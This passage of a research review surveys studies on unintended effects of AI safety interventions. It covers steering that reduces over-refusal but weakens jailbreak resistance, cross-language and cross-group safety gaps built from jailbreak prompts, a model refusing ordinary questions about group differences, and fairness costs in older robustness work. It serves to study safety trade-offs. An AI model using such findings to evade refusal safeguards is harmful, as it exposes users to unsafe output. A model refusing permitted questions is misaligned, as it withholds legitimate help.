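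Reversing the sign works there because the average effect is in the wrong direction. If only a minority of inputs move the wrong way, reversing the sign would harm the majority instead. Measures of agreement and separation can help a developer decide which behaviours to steer, but they describe a whole dataset, so they can't identify the minority of inputs to exempt.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether steering will succeed in an individual response, using the model's activations at up to the sixth token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Its most common error was classifying successful steering as too weak, which it did in 20% to 37% of successful cases.

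### Steering a model to refuse less

The harmed inputs are much easier to identify in Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026). They steered four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to reduce over-refusal. Such steering could also make the models less safe, so they ran three further checks. They tested general ability (knowledge, mathematics and fluency), the safety of responses to plainly harmful requests, and the safety of responses to harmful requests under adversarial framing, meaning with a jailbreak added. The adversarial test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 framings.

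Goyal and Daumé compared five methods. One used the mean difference described above. A linear probe used a direction from a classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations. A supervised vector was trained directly to make the desired responses more likely, and ReFT-r1 combined these two approaches. Partial orthogonalisation found a direction associated with false refusals, removed part of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and then deleted the resulting direction from the model's activations. For the other four methods, the training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the models would keep refusing them.

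The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. The safety scores are 1 minus the harmfulness score that an automated classifier assigned to the responses. The rows for the five methods show changes from the baseline.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plainly harmful requests | Safety under adversarial framing |
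|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Mean difference | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Every method made the model answer more harmless requests. Safety on plainly harmful requests barely changed except with the linear probe, and general ability did not change significantly. But under adversarial framing, the model lost 35% to 55% of its original safety score.

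These changes could easily have passed an evaluation without adversarial requests. On a test set split equally between harmless and plainly harmful requests, the mean-difference vector would raise the average score from 0.905 to 0.925. That gain would disappear if adversarial requests made up only about 7% of the test set.

The last two columns differ partly because the model had different baseline scores on plain and disguised requests. In terms of signal detection theory, plainly harmful requests lie far beyond the refusal threshold, while many disguised ones lie close to it, so the same shift in the threshold changes far more responses to disguised requests. The linear probe lowered the score on disguised requests from 0.55 to 0.25. If the safety scores are treated as refusal rates, the same shift should lower the score on plain requests from 0.97 to about 0.86. The observed score was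 0.87, so a single shift explains almost the whole result. By the same reasoning, the mean-difference vector should have lowered the score on plain requests to 0.87, but the score fell only to 0.93. Beyond the effect of the different baselines, that vector seems to have affected disguised requests more strongly.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that this may happen because adversarial framing moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would then also make it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. They support this explanation with two-dimensional plots of the activations, which are suggestive but not conclusive because they leave out most of the information in the activations.

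The other three models also became less safe under adversarial framing with every method. The losses were 0.05 to 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.08 to 0.15 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.10 to 0.16 for Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's safety score on plainly harmful requests rose by 0.04 with all five methods. This gain may be due to chance, but a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the loss under adversarial framing.

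Training on examples of justified refusals did not solve the problem. When Goyal and Daumé left those examples out, Llama-3.1-8B's losses under adversarial framing were 0.27 to 0.32, not much larger than with them.

A second experiment found the same pattern without any attack. Models sometimes ignore a document they have been given and answer from memory, so Goyal and Daumé steered them to rely more on the document. They tested Llama-3.1-8B in three situations:

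- When the document contradicted the model's memory, the share of answers that followed the document rose from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57.
- When there was no document, accuracy started at 0.49 and changed by −0.06 to +0.03.
- When the document was on a related subject but did not contain the answer, accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

In one example of the last kind, the question is who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, but the document gives the 1996 winner. Ordinary users could easily supply such a document, for instance through a search tool that retrieves the wrong page. The harmed subgroup is questions paired with an irrelevant document, and a developer could identify these questions before steering.

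All these results come from small models and English prompts. They do not show how large the losses would be in the most capable current models.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can also unintentionally change behaviours other than refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths. The 96 test prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. Another language model rated each response for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

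Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Vectors that made the models take more initiative or explain more also tended to make them less concise, and vice versa.

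Ong and colleagues found that side effects often depended on which behaviour in a pair they steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

This undermines the common safety check of comparing two steering vectors by their cosine similarity. The similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, so it cannot predict opposite effects. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not predict how much it would change refusal, so a vector that looks unrelated to refusal may still weaken it.

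These effects are themselves averages over all six settings, so opposite effects in two settings could cancel out.

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of request directly in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They studied refusal in five categories, including copyright, sexual content and deception, and also studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. They represented each category by a plane spanned by two directions in the activations. They then removed one category's plane and measured how the model's preference for refusing over complying changed in every category.

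The changes spread well beyond the targeted category. In Llama-3-8B, the average change was 4.06 in the targeted category and 3.71 in the others, measured as a difference in log-probability. Removing random planes had an effect 319 times smaller. The spread was often lopsided. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but removing the plane for sexual content had little effect on refusals of deceptive requests.

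Sharma and colleagues attribute these side effects to two factors. The planes for two categories may overlap, so that removing one also removes part of the other. The removed plane may also lie close to the directions that track the model's overall decision to refuse or comply. Large side effects occurred mainly when both conditions held, and overlap alone predicted their size poorly. Among the larger models, the correlation between overlap and side-effect size was about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a qualitatively different pattern.

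Ordinary steering may have smaller side effects than those in this experiment, because removing a plane is a more drastic intervention than adding a vector, and the models had to begin each answer with the word "refuse" or "comply". The results still give developers a reason to test every category of request after an intervention aimed at only one.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. Their method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from each model, whereas measuring the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. From the ordinary responses, they fit a matrix $W$ that estimates how activations at the steered layer affect those at a later layer. They also train a probe $r_j$, a direction in the later activations that indicates how strongly a response shows behaviour $j$. The predicted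 effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$. Because the formula treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently, it can predict opposite effects for the two directions of a pair.

The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of large side effects than at ranking all of them. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39. Measurements from two separate halves of the prompts agreed much more closely, at 0.79 to 0.91, so measurement noise explains little of the low correlation.

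The method was also worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed in earlier steering experiments. A developer could use that average to identify sensitive behaviours and the method to predict which way each will move. But roughly a quarter to a third of the most prominent forecasts would have the wrong sign, so the developer would still need to test the steered model.

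The ratings are also uncertain. A second language model's ratings closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours.

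## Does alignment that works for one language or group harm another?

A safety intervention can also affect people differently depending on the language they write in or the social group they belong to. Researchers have found large differences in how safely models behave across languages and groups, but a study of finished models alone can show only a level disparity.

### Unequal protection from hateful content

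In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models resist requests for hateful text about 16 minority groups. They built 43,961 jailbreak prompts in English and Portuguese. Each prompt combined a hateful statement about a group, a setting such as a science-fiction story, and one of four jailbreak strategies, such as asking the model to play a character. They measured resistance by the defence rate, the share of prompts for which the model did not produce the hateful content.

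Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. In English, the rate was 12.3 percentage points above the overall mean for prompts about Black people and 8.1 points below it for prompts about disabled people. The groups ranked similarly in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller (4.9 points above and 4.1 below).

Brito and colleagues did not test the models without their safety training, so these disparities are in the level of protection and do not show how the training changed it. If a model without safety training would comply with nearly all such requests, the training can hardly have reduced anyone's protection.

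A comparison of two sizes of Qwen 3 suggests that some groups benefit more than others. The 1.7-billion-parameter version had a defence rate of 2%, with so little variation that no group can have been above about 4%. The 32-billion-parameter version had a rate of 16% overall, 31% for Black people, 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities. The disabled groups gained too, but much less. However, size is not a safety intervention, and the developers may have trained the two versions differently.

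The prompts for each group also differ in more than the group's name. Brito and colleagues drew a separate set of 2,000 hateful statements for each group in each language. If the statements about disabled people were milder on average, models might refuse them less often for that reason.

Brito and colleagues tested one intervention, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. They applied it to a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, using refusals by Google's Gemini as the preferred responses and the Llama model's own hateful answers as the rejected ones. In one run, they left all prompts about Native Americans out of training and then tested the model on them. Its defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In another run, they left out a jailbreak strategy that presents hate speech as an exercise in logic,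 and the defence rate against that strategy rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

Protection can thus extend to a group absent from the training data. But the test included no harmless prompts, so the model may just have become more likely to refuse in general. The obvious way to check for harm would be to ask it harmless questions about the same minority groups and see whether it refuses.

### When groups really do differ

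Some harmless questions call for an answer that distinguishes between groups. Certain diseases are more common among people of particular ancestries, and a Catholic diocese may have good reason to prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that safety-tuned models often avoid acknowledging such differences. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 280 realistic questions about medicine, law, policy and education. The model refused 34.3% of them and handled group differences appropriately in only 39.8%.

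Pan and colleagues did not test a version without safety tuning, so these figures do not show that the tuning caused the refusals. In their main experiment, the model made the opposite error, saying too often that group differences mattered. It had to classify 1,624 prompts by whether a correct answer requires recognising a difference between groups. It gave no usable answer to 26.8% of them and said yes to 88.6% of the rest, although yes was correct for only about half of the prompts. It was right on 65.9% of the prompts where differences mattered, but on only 11.3% of those where groups should be treated alike. A model that ignored group differences would have done better on those.

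The researchers then fine-tuned the model on explanations written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-Chat, and later repaired the explanations that had become more harmful. After both stages, accuracy on the equal-treatment prompts had risen to 72.6%, while accuracy on the prompts where differences mattered had barely changed, at 65.2%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained 24.7 points overall, but its accuracy where differences mattered fell from 57.8% to 53.2%, a drop that was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

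The repair was needed because the first stage made some explanations more harmful, a problem that accuracy did not measure. Pan and colleagues compared each explanation from the first stage with the original model's explanation for the same prompt. A toxicity classifier flagged possible problems and a language model confirmed them. The new explanation was more harmful in 435 cases, or 26.8% of the prompts. In the diocese example, the original model wrongly but harmlessly answered that hiring should depend on qualifications. The fine-tuned model answered correctly but added that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality.

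The paired design makes it possible to estimate the fraction harmed, which is 26.8%. This is not a net effect, because the audit did not count explanations that became less harmful. The median toxicity score rose by 7% from a level close to zero.

The repair stage reduced the 435 cases to 119. But Pan and colleagues made the repair examples from the same test prompts they used to count the remaining cases, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

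### Reducing one bias and worsening another

Attempts to make earlier language models less toxic worsened their handling of minority dialects, and attempts to reduce stereotyping can have similar side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four techniques for reducing bias on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied each technique to each model four times, targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession, for a total of 160 experiments. After each experiment, they measured all four kinds of bias and compared the results with the original model's.

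- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid a particular stereotype.
- Logit steering removes a direction associated with the bias from the activations at one late layer.
- Activation patching removes the same direction at the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes a small part of the model's weights.

The researchers used StereoSet, a benchmark in which each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. One item introduces a Hispanic neighbour. The continuations say that he doesn't speak English, that he went to college and teaches, or that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage for which it prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. A combined score, called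 ICAT, rewards both coherence and balance:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

Chand and colleagues found that the combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. Scores for the three untargeted biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. Attempts to reduce racial bias lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.20 points.

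These losses are harms because the same model did better on the same items before the intervention, but not all of them were hidden. Attempts to reduce racial bias also lowered the score for race, by 1.70 points on average, and attempts to reduce profession bias lowered the score for profession by 3.16. Even a developer who checked only the target would have rejected many of these interventions. Harm is harder to notice when the target improves, and a plot of the individual experiments shows that many reduced stereotyping on the target but increased it elsewhere.

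A lower combined score does not always mean more bias. Suppose a model has an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60, which gives a combined score of 72. If an intervention reduces the SS to 55 but also reduces the LMS to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2, even though the model stereotypes less. The score falls because the model has become less coherent, which is a different harm.

The results for religion are especially uncertain because that category has only 78 items. If a model with an LMS of 90 changes its preference on one item, its combined score can move by about 2.3 points, nearly as much as the largest average effects. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that StereoSet reflects the stereotypes of modern English-speaking cultures, and that critics doubt whether all its items describe harmful stereotypes. The benchmark measures which sentences a model assigns higher probability to, so it does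 not show how often users would encounter a stereotype.

### The same instruction in sixteen languages

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that a safety instruction reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares the instruction to programmes that teach sex offenders to express remorse without changing how they behave.

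Fukui ran 1,584 simulations. In each one, ten agents run by the same language model played residents of a facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario introduced sexual themes, coercion and punishment for those who resisted. Fukui instructed some, all or none of the agents to refuse to take part in harmful acts and to protect vulnerable people. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke another language.

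The main outcome was a collective pathology index:

$$\text{CPI} = z(M) + z(S) - z(P)$$

$M$ is the share of utterances that contain private thoughts, which the agents mark with brackets or asterisks. $S$ is the share with sexual content, and $P$ is the share with protective content. Fukui identified both kinds of content with keyword lists. $z$ converts each share into the number of standard deviations it is above or below average. A higher index is supposed to mean that the agents withdraw into private thought, tolerate sexual content and stop protecting one another.

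The first study compared English and Japanese in Llama 3.3 70B. When all ten agents received the instruction, the index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui reports these changes as Hedges' $g$ values of −1.844 in English and +0.771 in Japanese. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If both effects are real, this is a qualitative interaction.

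The evidence for the increase in Japanese is much weaker than for the decrease in English. Each condition had only 15 simulations, and the 95% confidence interval for the Japanese effect runs from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui neither predicted the reversal nor preregistered this first study. A later study, with ten simulations per condition, did not find the reversal in two other models.

| Model | Effect in English ($g$) | Effect in Japanese ($g$) |
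|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.844 (p < .001) | +0.771 (p = .038) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.210 (p = .012) | −0.497 (p = .269) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.617 (p = .167) | −0.144 (p = .745) |

The later study is not a clean test of the reversal either, because the instruction did not reliably make the other two models use more protective language. The instruction may have affected those models differently or hardly at all.

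It is also unclear whether the higher index in Japanese represents harm. Llama's Japanese-speaking agents used protective words 63% more often with the instruction than without it. The share who refused when the authority figure ordered silence also rose, from 52% to 74%. The index still rose because private thoughts and sexual keywords outweighed these improvements. With the instruction, 69% of the private thoughts came at the turn that introduced sexual themes. Fukui interprets these thoughts as withdrawal, but they could also express discomfort or reluctance to take part. The keyword count might also include cases where an agent names a sexual act to object to it.

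Fukui argues that the protective language in Japanese was ineffective. About 89% of it was general appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or suggested another course of action. The instruction increased the amount of protective language in Japanese but did not make it more specific, since the share of general appeals was the same with and without the instruction.

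A second study extended the experiment to 16 languages, using only Llama. The index rose in eight, including Dutch, Italian, French and Japanese, and fell in the other eight, including English, Russian and Turkish. Fukui reports that the two sets separate completely, which was inevitable because the direction of the change defined the sets.

The slopes are more informative. As the share of agents with the instruction increased, the index fell in the second set of languages (−0.49, p < .0001) and rose by a statistically insignificant amount in the first (+0.20). Together, the 16 languages provide better evidence of unequal benefit than of harm. Only the change in private thoughts differed significantly between the two sets, so the result depends heavily on counting such thoughts as pathological.

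Fukui also looked for a connection with culture, using a measure of how far people in a country accept unequal power. It had a correlation of 0.474 with the effect of the instruction on a second index, but the p-value was .064, so chance could explain the relationship. In the abstract, Fukui connects this correlation to the split between languages in the pathology index. The analysis itself concerns the second index, which is meant to capture a gap between what the agents say and what they do:

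$$\text{DI} = z(M) + z(P) - z(S)$$

This dissociation index rose with the instruction in 15 of the 16 languages. The index would also rise if the instruction worked as intended, by increasing protective language and reducing sexual content, but Fukui interprets the rise as a nearly universal hidden harm.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as a comparison

Safety can change unevenly across languages even when a developer is not trying to change it. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They translated these from English into eight other languages and trained separate versions of each model on each language. They tested the models with 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language used for fine-tuning.

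The table shows how often three of the models complied with the harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Compliance in English | Compliance in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
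| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After fine-tuning in Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. With a gentler training setting, its compliance with harmful requests in Hindi rose slightly instead, to 25.3%. The apparent improvement in Qwen3-0.6B may be a sign of damage, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

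Fine-tuning the larger Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English generally reduced its compliance with harmful requests in English. But the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. A developer who tested only in English could miss this harm and conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

Hawkins and colleagues compared each model with its original version, so they measured actual losses of safety and not just disparities in its level. These losses are not evidence against any safety intervention, but they mean that a developer who finds a loss in Portuguese after safety fine-tuning cannot assume that the safety examples caused it. A control model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning in Portuguese would help separate the effect of the safety examples from that of fine-tuning itself, as the control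 trained on plain harmless prompts did in Gupta, Shah and Zhang's study of jailbreaks.

Some of the increase in compliance could reflect better language skills. Most models initially complied less in the other languages than in English, perhaps because they were worse at writing useful answers in them. Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers into English before an automated judge assessed them, and such judges' errors can vary with language. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and the effects were generally smaller in the larger ones.

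The effects may be uneven because some models do not represent safety and language separately. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied three models in eight languages with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, features that predicted harmful or harmless responses pointed in similar directions to those that identified the prompt's language. The overlap was greatest in the late layers, where the safety signals were also strongest. In Gemma-2-9B, the two kinds of feature were largely separate.

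Upadhyaya and Sikdar then suppressed or strengthened the safety features while the models were writing. The degree of overlap predicted how much this reduced the models' fluency and their ability to stay in the intended language. In one case, the output switched to another language entirely. An intervention on safety features could therefore damage output in one language but not another, and the languages at risk could differ from model to model.

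## What did earlier robustness research in machine learning find?

Between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, researchers found similar harms in image classifiers and early language models. Developers had trained these models to resist attacks, allowed them to decline uncertain cases, or made them less likely to produce abusive text. These changes improved overall scores but helped some groups much less than others and left some worse off.

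### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with changes too slight for a person to notice that nevertheless make a classifier give the wrong label. In adversarial training, the developer finds the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the classifier on the altered version. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

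where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with the correct label $y$, $\delta$ a change no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error. The formula averages over all images, so it permits a loss in one class in return for a larger gain in another.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. They compared an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes.

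| Class | Error on ordinary images | Error on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

All four classes became more robust, but cats gained 17 points and cars gained 66. All four also lost accuracy on ordinary images, cats by far the most. When a single score covers both ordinary and altered images, the network can improve overall but get worse on one class. If attackers altered 30% of the images, the network's overall error would fall by about 7 points, but its error on cats would rise by about 11.

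To check whether the wider gaps were just a by-product of lower overall accuracy, Xu and colleagues analysed a simpler case mathematically. In this case, two classes are equally common, but one is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. They proved that adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards the harder class. On ordinary examples, this raises the error for the harder class and lowers it for the easier one.

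Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement to separate an easy class from a hard one. The easy class has mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. An attacker can shift any measurement by 1 towards the other class. The best threshold is −0.78 without attacks and −0.34 with them.

| | Threshold at −0.78 | Threshold at −0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, attacked | 11.0% wrong | 4.8% wrong |
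| Hard class, attacked | 8.3% wrong | 12.1% wrong |
| Average, attacked | 9.6% wrong | 8.5% wrong |
| Easy class, not attacked | 1.3% wrong | 0.4% wrong |
| Hard class, not attacked | 3.0% wrong | 4.7% wrong |

At the old threshold, attacked examples of the easy class are about two and a half times as dense as those of the hard class. Moving the threshold therefore corrects more errors in the easy class than it causes in the hard one. Average robustness improves, but accuracy on the hard class falls with or without an attack.

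This outcome is not inevitable. When Xu and colleagues put more emphasis on the classes with the most errors, the worst class on CIFAR-10 improved, while average accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average improved as well. There, one version of their method had an average error of 7.7% on ordinary images, compared with 9.4% for standard adversarial training. The worst class's error fell from 19.8% to 12.8% on ordinary images and from 73.7% to 64.0% under attack.

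More recent work has found similar effects on larger datasets. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, tested a network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 94.1% to 70.3% but raised the error on ordinary images from 20.9% to 32.2%. It also raised the standard deviation of the error across classes on ordinary images from 15.7 to 17.8 points. A version that also taught the network to recognise how an image had been altered lowered these three figures to 32.7%, 26.7% and 16.8 points. On ordinary images, it was still less accurate than the network without adversarial training, and its error varied more across classes.

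*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that cats were the least robust class in 13 of them and dogs in the other four. Models with higher average robustness tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which the paper describes as a tension between robustness and fairness. But its figures suggest unequal benefit more than harm. Cats, the weakest class in the model with the largest gap, had a robustness score of 0.218, which was higher than the 0.158 scored by the strongest classes in the model with the smallest gap.

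### Letting a model decline uncertain cases

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstaining can raise accuracy overall while lowering it for one group.

They explain the effect with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is correct and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. With a threshold of $\tau$, the model answers correctly when the margin is at least $\tau$, answers wrongly when it is at most $-\tau$, and abstains in between. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of cases with a margin below $\tau$, the accuracy on answered cases is

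$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases belong to a majority group with an average margin of 1, and the other 100 belong to a minority group with an average margin of −0.5. Margins in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results when the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered cases |
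|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no abstention | 757 | 143 | 0 | 84% |
| Majority, with abstention | 450 | 20 | 430 | 96% |
| Minority, no abstention | 31 | 69 | 0 | 31% |
| Minority, with abstention | 7 | 31 | 62 | 18% |
| All, no abstention | 788 | 212 | 0 | 79% |
| All, with abstention | 457 | 51 | 492 | 90% |

Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero, where the model is least confident. Most of the wrong answers in the majority group have margins close to zero, so abstention removes 86% of them but only 41% of the correct ones. In the minority group, the model is often confidently wrong and its correct answers tend to be hesitant, so abstention removes 77% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls in the minority, but overall accuracy rises because the majority supplies most of the cases. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric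 margin distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

Whether the minority is harmed depends on which outcome matters. The model gives the minority fewer than half as many wrong answers as before, which is a benefit if a wrong answer does more damage than no answer. But people in the minority who receive an answer have less reason to trust it, and a developer who advertises 90% accuracy would badly mislead them. Abstention also changes which cases count toward accuracy, so the accuracy figures with and without it describe different sets of cases. Jones and colleagues left the downsides of abstention to future research.

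Researchers used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text to test models that could decline to answer. Average accuracy on the answered cases rose on all five datasets as the models declined more often. The worst group's accuracy fell steadily on CelebA, where the model had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Results for the worst group were mixed on three other datasets. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved. When the MultiNLI model answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

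The models were often confidently wrong because they relied on spurious cues, features that usually accompany the right answer but do not determine it. In one of the datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does worst on patients with fluid and no tube, who may be undiagnosed and untreated.

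Jones and colleagues also tested models trained to do well on their worst group. These models started with similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that combining worst-group training with abstention can fail. With standard training, a classifier of toxic online comments reduced its error from 5.35% to 0.75% by leaving 30% of comments undecided. The error rate was 19.9 points higher for comments mentioning white people than for those mentioning no identity group, and abstention narrowed this gap only to 11.4 points. With worst-group training, overall error rose as the classifier abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. The test set had only 276 comments mentioning white people, so the estimates for that group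 are rough.

Another remedy is to measure confidence differently, but this doesn't work on every dataset. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three image-text matching models on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against land or water backgrounds. It measured confidence by how far the best label's score exceeded the runner-up's, with a threshold meant to let the models answer 80% of cases. The models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average for the group they answered least. Using the best label's score alone cut that gap to 4 to 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

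### Making language models less toxic

Before developers trained chatbots to refuse requests, they tried to stop language models from writing abuse and slurs. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods for doing this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, and another used a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's activations while it wrote. A third combined GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a second model, and the fourth generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic.

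All four made the model less toxic, but they also made it worse at handling harmless text by or about minorities. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Adjusting the activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African American English. The model therefore got worse at predicting both White-aligned and minority tweets, but by different amounts, and a toxicity score would not have shown this damage.

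Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and one method raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. Such extreme ratios are a poor guide to usable systems, because perplexity was nearly infinite at the method's default strength. In a more informative test, crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models' text was consistently worse on the African American English prompts, especially at staying on topic.

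Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed documents that a classifier labelled toxic, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. After a non-toxic prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 17%.

The filter also created new disparities. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on the sentences about women. Among four ethnic groups, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened predictions most for that text.

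Losing so much training data would weaken any model, so a useful comparison is with a smaller, unfiltered model (417 million parameters) that had about the same overall loss, a measure of prediction error. On texts that the classifier rated as likely to be toxic, the filtered model's loss was 3.52, compared with 2.91 for the unfiltered model. On the least toxic texts, the filtered model did slightly better. Filtering had therefore harmed the model's predictions on particular kinds of text, and not just its general ability.

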